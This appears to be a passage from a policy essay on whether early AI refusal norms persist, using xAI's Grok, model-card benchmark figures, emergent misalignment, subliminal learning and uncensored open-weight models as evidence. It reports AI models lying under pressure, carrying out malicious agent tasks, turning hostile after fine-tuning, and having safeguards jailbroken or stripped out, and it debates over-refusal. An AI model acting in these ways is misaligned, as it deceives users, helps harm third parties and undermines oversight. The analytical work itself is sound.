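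xAI's explanation put the blame on a software update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. These told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. None of this mentions Jews or Hitler. But an instruction to match the tone of a post makes the post the standard for the reply, and under a hateful post the reply that fits best is another hateful one. The instruction to be engaging rewarded playing along, and the one about giving offence weakened a reason to stop. xAI said that the instructions had led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases and to reinforce whatever leanings users brought, including hate speech in the same thread.

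xAI added that the underlying language model was not the cause. This is partly right, because the behaviour began when the instructions were added and mostly stopped when they were removed. But xAI had also trained the model, and with firmer training against hate speech, three sentences about tone might not have caused this behaviour.

Grok 4, a new model, came out the day after the antisemitic posts. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that it behaved questionably from the start, as earlier versions had. When users asked what it thought about a contested subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's views before replying. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked for the company's position in order to match it. No instruction had requested this behaviour, and xAI removed it with a few lines of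 instructions in the prompt.

xAI could add or remove most of these behaviours within hours or days. The polite manner that a model acquires in training was evidently no great obstacle to a developer who wanted something else, or who made a careless mistake. Because the changes were so shallow, though, they tell us little about whether a departure can last.

Later models may be even more sensitive to their instructions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes an automated audit that puts models in invented scenarios and tries to get them to help with misuse. In scenarios where it acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, Grok 4.20 cooperated 18% of the time, rising to 32% when the system prompt also pushed it towards misuse. Grok 4 had cooperated 16% of the time in both conditions. xAI attributes the increase to the fact that the new model follows system prompts more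 closely, which is an improvement for most purposes but also makes a bad prompt more dangerous.

xAI blamed an unauthorised change in May and a faulty update in July. It never claimed that a chatbot may praise Hitler, so its reactions confirmed the norm by the test that the International Court of Justice applied to states. But xAI kept up its wider complaint that rivals are too cautious. Eight months later Musk posted that "Grok 4.20 is BASED" (slang for saying what one thinks regardless of disapproval), and he and X presented it as the least politically correct chatbot (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*).

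### The rule behind the prompts

xAI's training policy changed far less than its prompts did. Under the policy in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the model should turn down a request when the user plainly means to break the law, but should still answer questions that are merely sensitive or controversial. The wording for Grok 4.20 the following April was almost identical. For Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, in the summer of 2026, the company wrote of clear intent to cause severe harm or engage in criminal activity, again with a warning against over-refusal. The rule has therefore outlasted three changes of model, so if duration is counted in model generations, this departure has lasted.

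xAI's rule is narrower than the mainstream one because it lets Grok refuse only requests that are criminal or severely harmful. When Askell and colleagues defined "harmless" in 2021, they included avoiding offensive and discriminatory output. Under xAI's rule, Grok should write an offensive joke or a one-sided political essay if asked, but should refuse to help with fraud.

xAI's defences against the worst crimes are very like its rivals'. Its framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, has a "basic refusal policy" for serious crime and stronger safeguards for requests connected with mass violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify the steps at which someone attempting a biological or chemical attack would most need help, such as obtaining restricted materials or making a pathogen replicate. Filters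 scan conversations for those narrow topics and return a short refusal. At the end of 2025, xAI relied on the basic policy alone for cyber attacks because it judged its models still less capable than a human professional.

The framework sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it says it believes when asked neutrally. The second limit is lenient, and Grok has come close to exceeding it. xAI's model cards report dishonesty rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering. The rate for Grok 4.20 was 27%, on a modified version of the test. The framework also allows xAI to release a model if it judges that the benefits outweigh a risk identified by a benchmark.

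xAI mentions in passing that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests even without any safety-specific training data". If this is true, a developer that did nothing at all about safety would still end up with some refusals, and it would take extra work to get rid of them. xAI gives no figures, and its remark concerns malicious requests, which leaves open whether discretionary refusals appear unbidden too.

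### xAI's own figures

For some time xAI was slow to publish safety results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that safety reports had become standard in the industry and that Musk himself had long warned about the dangers of AI. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed about six weeks after the launch. A year later Forkast made the same complaint about Grok 4.5, whose card is dated six days after its release.

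The cards report how often each model gave in to harmful requests.

| Model and date of card | Harmful chat requests answered | Malicious agent tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 7% (reasoning first), 5% (replying directly) | 14%, 4% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Under 0.5% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 1.10% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | Not reported |

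The chat column comes from a test in which xAI sends the model requests that break xAI's own policy, in six languages, and a second model judges whether it refused. xAI used several thousand requests for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the requests concern serious crimes and lists child sexual abuse material first. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier cards had mistakenly covered only the English requests, so their results are not comparable with later ones.

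The drop from Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 looks like real progress, because xAI tested both on the same set of requests. The later rise to 1.10% doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes requests whose intent ranges from clear to well hidden, and these may be harder to recognise as harmful. The fall to 0.93%, reported in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), is too small to mean much. On a test of 3,000 requests, it would be a drop from 33 harmful answers to 28, which could easily happen by chance.

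The agent column is more worrying. It comes from AgentHarm, a published benchmark that asks a model to carry out fraud, cybercrime and harassment with software tools. Grok 4.20 complied in 30% of cases, about twice as often as the worse of the two versions of Grok 4.1, although it refused nearly all harmful requests in chat. Evidently, a model can learn to refuse harmful questions and still carry out harmful tasks. xAI dropped this benchmark from the summer cards just as it was starting to sell Grok mainly for agent work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company was pitching Grok 4.5 more as a tool for coding and agents than as a consumer chatbot.

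In its place, the company reports results on HackerBench, its own set of hacking tasks and requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the requests that xAI thinks a model should refuse, compared with 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 25.0% for GPT-5.5 and 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused none of the harmless ones. xAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so we would expect its own model to do well. Even so, xAI was known for answering requests that other companies' models refused, and by then it was advertising that Grok refused more than they did.

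Results for disguised requests are mixed. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, compliance fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on xAI's main collection of jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, another suite the company used.

SpaceXAI reports that neither model complied with any request for child sexual abuse material, on a test that includes longer conversations. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 in long conversations look worse, but Anthropic also counted overly detailed answers to innocent-looking questions as failures.

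### What outside tests found

Grok's best result in outside testing is in biology. *RefusalBench* tests models on research topics at three levels of sensitivity, with 47 prompts at each level and five trials of each prompt. A separate set of 75 trials uses requests that any model ought to refuse. Nine of the models refused at least 95% of those, but their refusal rates on harmless questions varied widely. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless trials, the Claude Opus models between 33% and 77%, GPT-5.5 58%, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 91%.

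The benchmark combines the two abilities in a score called Youden's J, which is the share of clearly dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model would get 1. Grok 4.20 got 0.97, the highest of 22 models. Kimi got 0.09 by refusing nearly everything, and Amazon's Nova Pro got the same score while refusing almost nothing on the three main levels.

This is strong evidence for xAI's original complaint. If a model can answer almost every harmless question in a field as sensitive as biology and still refuse the dangerous ones, then many of the refusals by other developers' models in that field aren't needed for safety. However, the result covers only one field and a few dozen harmless prompts, and Grok isn't permissive throughout. It refused 54% of the borderline trials and 82% of those on research that could be used to cause harm, while Google's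 Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3% and 17%.

LatchBio, which also tests models on biology, found something similar for Grok 4.6. Grok was the only model in that test to score above 50% both at refusing disguised dangerous requests and at completing routine research. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done worse. LatchBio attributes the result mainly to the model's own judgement and much less to filters. LatchBio has some connection to xAI, which names it as an evaluator whose work complements the company's own testing before and after release.

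Grok does worst on antisemitism. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published an index of how well chatbots recognise and rebut anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist claims. Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok scored 21. The ADL ran its tests before Grok 4.20 came out, so the score is for an older model.

A score of 21 is compatible with the low figures in xAI's cards, because xAI tests whether the model refuses to help with crimes, while the ADL tests whether it challenges claims, most of which are legal to make in the United States. A chatbot could refuse every request about nerve agents and still score very badly on the index if it discussed conspiracy theories without challenging them. How bad it is to leave a claim unchallenged depends partly on the claim. Few people would defend a chatbot that treats Holocaust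 denial as an open question, but people disagree much more about what it should say in a dispute over Zionism, and a model designed to stay out of politics could lose points for doing so. The index is therefore good evidence that Grok departed from the mainstream in how it treats hateful speech, but weaker evidence about how much of the gap is a fault.

### Where the company and outsiders disagree

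The evidence conflicts most clearly on self-harm. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, reported that Grok did not direct users to help or to a trusted adult unless they mentioned self-harm in the most explicit terms. xAI's figures from the summer suggest almost the opposite. Grok 4.5 failed 0.5% of the company's self-harm tests and Grok 4.6 failed 0.84%. SpaceXAI counts a response as a failure if it refuses without pointing the user to help or misses a hint of self-harm.

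xAI may simply have fixed the problem in the intervening six months. Its audit of persistent delusions points that way. Grok 4.1 validated users' delusions in 8% of the scenarios, twice as often as Grok 4, and Grok 4.20 did so in only 2%. Unfortunately, the summer figures can't settle the matter for the people Common Sense Media was worried about. When xAI published the two summer cards, it had not yet put Grok 4.5 or Grok 4.6 on its consumer website and phone apps or on X. The company had tested the model that programmers used, and teenagers were still talking to an older one.

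The cards also leave out much of what made Grok notorious. The refusal figures cover only text, not the sexualised pictures of real people that led regulators in several countries to open the investigations mentioned in Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*. They also don't cover the erotic companion characters, a project the company reportedly dropped in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

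Former employees described safety at xAI much more negatively than the cards do. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary of American reporting from February 2026, quotes one calling safety a dead area at the company. Another said Musk was actively trying to make the model more unhinged because he regarded safety as a kind of censorship. These accounts are anonymous, and two months later Grok 4.20 refused nearly all the harmful chat requests in xAI's test. The accounts and the test result could both be accurate, because Musk might have wanted fewer refusals of lawful requests while his engineers trained the model to refuse more requests for help with crimes.

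### A narrower departure than the advertising

xAI departed from mainstream norms on discretionary refusals and has not returned to them. It still trains Grok on a rule that it should answer controversial requests. Its enforcement of hard prohibitions, at least in chat, moved closer to its rivals' standard. xAI had accepted in 2023 that it should guard against catastrophe, so this change was more a late follow-through on that commitment than a reversal.

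Grok's political stance is harder to judge, because xAI's tests don't match its advertising. While Musk was celebrating "based" answers, his company was testing Grok 4.5 for "epistemic bias". A model fails this test if it frames the facts in favour of one side of a contentious issue, or if it "expresses opinions where it should stay neutral". That standard is very close to the mainstream norm. Grok 4.5 failed 20.4% of the time, a rate that SpaceXAI called "contained". The card for Grok 4.6 has no such figure.

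Much of the convergence involved methods borrowed from rivals. xAI says that it trained Grok 4.20 to reason about its refusal policy using a technique similar in spirit to one from OpenAI, and it took one of its tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from Anthropic. The tool behind its automated audit is also built on one of Anthropic's. A newcomer that wants to prevent catastrophic misuse can copy methods that rivals have already published, which takes less work than inventing new ones. But developers who use these methods can still choose what their models refuse, and xAI used them to train a model that refused far fewer harmless biology questions than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

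Other causes of xAI's safeguards had nothing to do with what OpenAI and Anthropic chose in 2021. xAI states that its framework complies with a California law on frontier AI, which took effect two days after xAI last updated the framework. By the summer of 2026, xAI was also selling Grok inside Microsoft Office and through Snowflake and Databricks, which supply data software to businesses. Business customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that helps with crimes. Either the law or these customers could have led xAI to adopt much the same safeguards even if ChatGPT had never refused anything.

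Departing from safety norms did xAI some harm, but the harm is hard to separate from the company's other troubles. In the week of the former employees' complaints, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving xAI. Some were starting new ventures, and Musk described the changes as a reorganisation. Grok's survival is also weak evidence that an ordinary company could survive the same choices. According to IBTimes UK, SpaceX earns large sums by renting computers to other AI developers, and one of its biggest customers is Anthropic, whose cautious assistant Grok was meant to outdo.

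## Do the old norms travel in the training data?

Within days of its wider release in December 2023, Grok was citing OpenAI's rules when it refused requests. Jax Winterbourne, a security tester, posted a screenshot in which Grok declined to help because the request went "against OpenAI's use case policy". The Daily Dot reproduced another exchange in which Grok told a user to report bad answers to OpenAI's support address.

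xAI would later copy some safety methods from its rivals on purpose, but it plainly hadn't meant to copy this. The episode suggested that a developer can inherit norms it rejects. If that happens often, the early assistants influence later ones even when the later developer objects, and without any pressure from customers or regulators.

### Chatbots that gave the wrong name

xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed the web. It was "full of ChatGPT outputs", he wrote, and xAI had accidentally picked some up with the rest of its training text. Some users suspected that xAI had used OpenAI's code, as The Hindu reported. Babuschkin denied this in the statement that the Daily Dot printed, and added that the problem was very rare and that future versions of Grok would not have it.

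Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, doubted that this was an accident. According to CCStartup's *Elon Musk’s new AI bot, Grok, causes stir* (2023), a reprint of an Ars Technica article, he thought it more likely that xAI had fine-tuned Grok (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using answers from ChatGPT. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. In 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk admitted that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, Semafor reported. According to TechRound, he answered "partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked about it, and said that AI companies generally distil one another. His admission makes Willison's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't settle what happened in 2023.

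The two explanations have very different implications for lock-in. Text on the public web reaches every developer, including those that want to avoid ChatGPT. Training on a rival's answers is a shortcut that a developer chooses, and could give up if it were willing to pay for other data.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had the same trouble a year later. Neowin reported that when the AI researcher Lucas Beyer asked its V3 model what it was, the model identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, a TechCrunch article reprinted by EMEA Tribune, reported that the model also gave instructions for OpenAI's programming interface when asked about DeepSeek's. Mike Cook, an AI researcher quoted in the article, thought the model had obviously been exposed to ChatGPT's responses somewhere, but he couldn't tell where.

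Eight attempts are very few, and the answer depends on how the question is worded. When Willison first asked V3 "what model are you?", it claimed to be based on GPT-4. When he later asked "what deepseek model are you?", it gave the right name, but his question already contained it. Models also misidentify themselves as Chinese chatbots. Google's Gemini Pro, when asked in Chinese, sometimes claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. Models seem to pick up the identity of whichever chatbot is prominent in the relevant text.

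A model that calls itself ChatGPT also may not refuse the same requests. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 refused none of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*. The mistaken identities are good evidence that ChatGPT's words got into other companies' models, but poor evidence that those models kept its norms.

### Grok's politics, test by test

Political stance is a better place to look for unwanted inheritance, because Musk said publicly what he wanted and outsiders have tested Grok repeatedly.

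In December 2023, users found Grok giving progressive answers about social justice, climate change and transgender identities. David Rozado, a research scientist, gave it the Political Compass, an online quiz that plots agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions on two axes, left to right and authoritarian to libertarian. Grok scored as left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk responded by promising "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

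For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. They had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The changes the newspaper tracked included edits to the system prompt, so the results reveal little about what Grok had learned in training.

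In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models political questions that researchers had designed and requested 30-word answers. A reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the scores.

| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
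| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Since GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, there must have been about 30 questions. Grok's left-only answers therefore outnumbered its right-only ones by about two, which could easily be chance. It is much clearer that Grok takes sides, since it did so in nearly three-quarters of its answers. Mediaite counts Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced of the six, but Gemini usually gave both positions in the same answer, whereas Grok tended to argue for the left on one subject and the right on another.

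The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leaned left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. This can't fully explain how models lean, because the six developers presumably drew on much the same web, yet their models gave exclusively left-leaning answers from 7% to 80% of the time. Shared data may set a starting point, but what a company does afterwards evidently makes a large difference.

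Gab's Arya is the strongest evidence of inheritance in the table. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model on Christian values and conservative principles, yet half of Arya's answers were exclusively left-leaning and hardly any were exclusively right-leaning. Gab is small and may have done little training of its own, so Arya might show what happens when a developer wants to leave the mainstream but can't spend much on it. Grok's answer on trans rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, which The Decoder takes as a sign that someone intervened on that subject.

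Grok looks more conservative on the Political Compass. *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing*, an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze (2026), describes a test by a systems engineer in Denmark who calls himself Zapador. He gave each model the quiz at least five times and averaged the results. Grok 4.3, 4.5 and 4.6 scored at or to the right of the centre, while most other models scored on the left. Grok 4.3 was the furthest right of the three, and Grok 4.6, the newest, was the closest to the centre line. Rozado had placed Grok to the left of ChatGPT on the same quiz, so Grok has probably moved right, although the two men may have asked the questions differently.

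In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 American congressional and governors' races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

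### Why a forced answer misleads

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model rates the Republican as the better answer with 55% confidence in every race and always gives its likelier answer. It will choose Republicans 100% of the time, as will a model that is 95% confident. Forcing a choice can therefore show which way a model leans, but very little about how strongly.

It can also produce an opinion that users would rarely see. Convovo sent its questions through the interface that programmers use. When the researchers asked the same question in the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok, both declined to recommend anyone. OpenAI objected to the study on these grounds. Parikh replied that simple prompts got past the apps' safeguards and produced much the same choices, and he expects the lean to influence broader conversations about which issues matter. Both points seem fair, but the refusal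 is more relevant to judging departures, because declining to endorse a candidate is the mainstream political stance and Grok's consumer app still followed it.

Some of the gap may come from what the models found through search just before answering. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. ChatGPT often relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press and Reddit. Grok was also more likely than ChatGPT to look up both candidates, and more willing to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal. Its 92% Republican record therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it just follows the party label.

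Quizzes with fixed answers have a similar weakness. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger, who led the 2023 study of over-refusal, and other colleagues showed that models often answer the Compass differently when they can reply in their own words. Small changes in wording can also change the answers. Somebody also has to decide where the political centre is. The Decoder mentions that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, although most Americans support it. In much of Europe, that answer would hardly count as left-wing.

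Grok 4.3 was the most right-leaning model on one test in 2026 and leaned slightly left on another. Results across the whole series suggest that xAI moved Grok rightwards from where it began, though unevenly and more on some subjects than others. It is unknown whether any remaining left lean comes from ChatGPT, the web in general or the people who rated Grok's answers.

### An invented character that became real

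The assistant Anthropic's researchers first made in 2021 often avoided harm, even though none of its sample conversations showed a refusal. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) offers an explanation of how a model fills such gaps and why later models fill them in similar ways.

A pretrained model continues a text by inferring what sort of person is writing it. In 2021 the researchers prompted it to continue the words of a helpful AI assistant, a kind of speaker that barely existed, so its training data contained almost no examples. The instructions specified little about the character beyond its helpfulness and good behaviour, and the model had to guess the rest. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the web filled up with its conversations and people's opinions of it. The next generation of models learned from this text what an AI assistant is like, although that character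 had begun as a guess nobody had thought about very hard.

If this is right, it is a clear example of path dependence, but the history is more complicated because hobbyists had the idea before Anthropic published it. AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-2, let players write their own scenarios from December 2019. A popular type began with a conversation between a human and a friendly, very helpful AI. One player recalls writing such a scenario in the summer of 2020.

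This doesn't count against the mechanism, but it makes the starting point look less accidental. If game players and researchers came up with the friendly helper separately, somebody would probably have come up with it anyway, so its survival is weak evidence of lock-in. The objection is stronger for the assistant form than for discretionary refusals, because an AI can be friendly and helpful and still write a love scene.

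### Teaching an answer, teaching a speaker

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), sets out a more general version of the idea. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, the researchers ask what sort of character would answer the message that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in general.

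This would explain how a model could pick up behaviour its developer never asked for. If a company trains its model on ChatGPT's solutions to maths problems to improve its maths, then on this account it also teaches the model to be the kind of speaker who writes those solutions, with that speaker's tone and some of its opinions.

Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it replied in German, even though the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Descriptions of a character can therefore change a model's behaviour without demonstrations, and nostalgebraist's argument depends on this. Marks and colleagues also cite a Claude model running a vending-machine business, which told a customer that it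 would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged that, but a human shopkeeper could naturally say it. Researchers have also found patterns inside models that are active when people in a text are being sarcastic or secretive, and boosting those patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too.

Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how fully it explains assistants' behaviour. It is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact, because for most pairs of behaviours one can imagine a character who would show both.

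Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay but doubted that web text matters much. He was discussing the worry that writing about dangerous AI could make later models dangerous. In his toy example, a model could become either a good character or a bad one. Web discussion of dangerous AI might shift the odds by a couple of bits, where each bit is a doubling, but post-training shifts them vastly more. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that web text makes the bad character four times as likely as the good one, and post-training then shifts the odds towards the good one by 20 bits, a factor of about a million. The good character would then be about 260,000 times as likely as the bad one.

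That calculation assumes that the two characters behave differently in training. If they give the same answers to every question the developer asks, post-training leaves the odds at four to one. The same applies to politics. If a company trains its model intensively on programming but never on the death penalty, the model's opinion of the death penalty will depend on what web text implies an AI assistant would think. Grok's record is at least consistent with this. It agreed with Musk on trans rights, a subject he cares about a great deal, and leaned left on many others that xAI may never have trained it on.

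### Small changes that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested how far a narrow change can spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without disclosing them. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how widely the change spread.

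One comparison model learned to write the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. This model did not become hostile. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that someone who secretly puts flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious or careless, while someone who supplies them on request is only following instructions. Refusals were also partly separate from the rest of the character. The hostile model still refused most harmful requests, unlike another comparison model trained to comply with them.

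Later experiments found the same spread in other subjects. Models trained to give incorrect medical answers behaved harmfully in unrelated settings. A model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Researchers also turned the harmless comparison into a technique called inoculation prompting, in which a developer rewrites the training prompts to ask explicitly for the behaviour.

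The technique should make departures easier. Training a model to insult people unprompted may make it spiteful in general, but if every insult in the training data answers a request for one, the model is more likely to learn obedience than spite. xAI attributed Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 to instructions in a prompt, not to training, so by that account it was not a case of emergent misalignment.

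### Traits in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They also tried this with a model that had become hostile in the way Betley and colleagues describe. After training on that model's numbers, a fresh copy gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, up from under 1%.

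The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting parameters. The signal seems to lie in small statistical patterns that only a closely related model picks up. Because xAI built its own models, Grok is unlikely to have acquired ChatGPT's attitudes through meaningless text, but it could have acquired them through ordinary text that expressed them.

Ordinary text may be hard to clean. Tillman's Forethought essay cites an experiment in which one model wrote answers favourable to some target, and other models filtered out the answers that showed this favour. A model trained on the remaining answers still picked up the favourable attitude, even when the filtering models knew what the target was. He also cites findings that models trained on literature about misbehaving AI can behave worse, and that post-training removes most but not all of this effect. Whether this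 effect matters in practice is disputed. The forecasting group AI Futures has argued that it won't, though Tillman thinks later work by Geodesic Research casts doubt on some of the group's arguments.

This kind of inheritance can preserve departures from the norms of 2021 as well as the norms themselves. If xAI trains each Grok partly on the output of the one before, as is common in the industry, Grok's willingness to answer controversial questions will carry over too. After several generations, training data might do more to keep Grok unusual than to bring it back to the mainstream.

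### Hard to move, or hard to aim?

The record mostly supports Tillman's concession that narrow behaviours are easy to retrain. A false name is easy to notice and correct. Refusals in a given field are also fairly well defined, and Grok's results in biology suggest that a developer can train them quite precisely. Even a habit that covers all of politics can be trainable if somebody can describe it precisely, as with "give both sides", which Gemini did in 93% of its answers.

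His expectation that general attitudes are harder to change needs some revision. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's general character with only 6,000 examples, so broad character isn't necessarily hard to change. However, they hadn't intended to make the model hostile, and a developer who wants a particular character has to produce it across thousands of subjects. A company that wants a consistently conservative assistant must decide what that implies for medical advice, foreign policy and jokes, and then check that training has produced it. On subjects the company overlooks, the model may default to the way AI assistants are portrayed on the web.

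Replacing the old norms mostly takes attention and money, and developers have very different amounts of both. xAI can afford to write new training data for any subject Musk complains about. Gab probably can't, and Arya's answers suggest that the old norms persist most easily in models whose developers lack the resources to replace them.

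## What do uncensored open-weight models show about the cost of leaving?

Gab had trouble giving its model a conservative outlook, but hobbyists with much less money have removed most of the refusals from thousands of open-weight models, whose parameters (or weights) are public. The process is cheap and needs only modest equipment. People usually call the result an uncensored model, though it may still refuse some requests.

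Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, did much to start the practice in 2023 by releasing uncensored chat models built on Meta's Llama. He wasn't quite the first, since he built on other people's work on a similar model. According to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant.

The models Hartford altered are the clearest case so far of norms spreading through training data. He explains in *Uncensored Models* that the makers of many small open models trained them on ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, so the models learned when to refuse and how to word it. In an example from one set of training data, a user asks the model to play a spy and hide the message "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, and the answer is that an AI assistant can't help with espionage. Developers may have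 adopted the early norms without ever making a decision about them, but the norms were easy to remove once somebody wanted to.

### Should the owner of a computer decide?

Hartford thought it was right for popular chatbots on the public web to resist answering dangerous questions, and he considered OpenAI's choices pretty good for general purposes. But he claimed an exception for models that people run themselves. By the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, a new exception can change a rule if enough others accept it.

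Hartford also wrote that ChatGPT broadly follows American popular culture and law, with a progressive bias, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. This is a fair objection to every assistant sharing one political stance, and the freedom to alter models has also let an American company remove Chinese state censorship from DeepSeek R1. But it is a better argument for many assistants with different values than for one that refuses nothing. Hartford's answer was that each community needs an unrestricted model to build on. That may be true, but Arya's left-leaning answers suggest that adding the new values is the harder part. Hartford also wanted to remove biased answers, and one reader asked how he would recognise them without applying his own bias.

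Hartford also argued that a model on someone's own computer should answer them without objecting, just as a toaster toasts when its owner wants. He held that users are responsible for what they do with the answer, as they would be with a knife or a car. This is convincing for requests that affect nobody else, such as a violent scene in a novel or an erotic story about adults. It is less convincing for another of his examples, people who are just curious about how to build a bomb, because a model can't tell them apart from people who intend to build one.

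Hartford asked GPT-4 to rebut him, expecting it to be more civil than his human critics, and published the exchange in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. GPT-4 objected that AI can affect society in ways a toaster can't, that a hate group could use an unrestricted model for propaganda, and that an obliging answer may still be false. Asked to argue the other side, it replied that the law should punish misuse, as it does with dangerous driving, and leave the tool alone. Hartford saw some validity in both sides but thought his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct".

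The driving comparison supports his critics at least as much as it supports him. Drivers need licences, and the police can see how they drive, but nobody sees what a person asks a model at home. Punishment also does little to prevent the worst crimes, because it comes after people have died and may not deter an attacker who expects to die too.

Altered models could encourage dangerous plans as well as provide dangerous information. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from WYSU, the counterterrorism researcher Samuel Hunter described altered models that respond with bubbly enthusiasm to a plan to build a bomb. He feared the effect on someone with no other social connection.

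So far the evidence of actual harm is mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an uncensored AI. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, and a role-play service on which some users evaded rules against sexual content about children. Uncensored models also have legitimate uses, such as helping security researchers study attacks and police simulate terrorist plots.

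A developer of software for removing refusals made a more political argument to NPR. He said that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that "will lock in power structures forever". His worry is reasonable for political speech, where a few companies' preferences could silence many people. It is much weaker for weapons, because wider access also gives power to people who want to kill at random.

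### What the altered models will do

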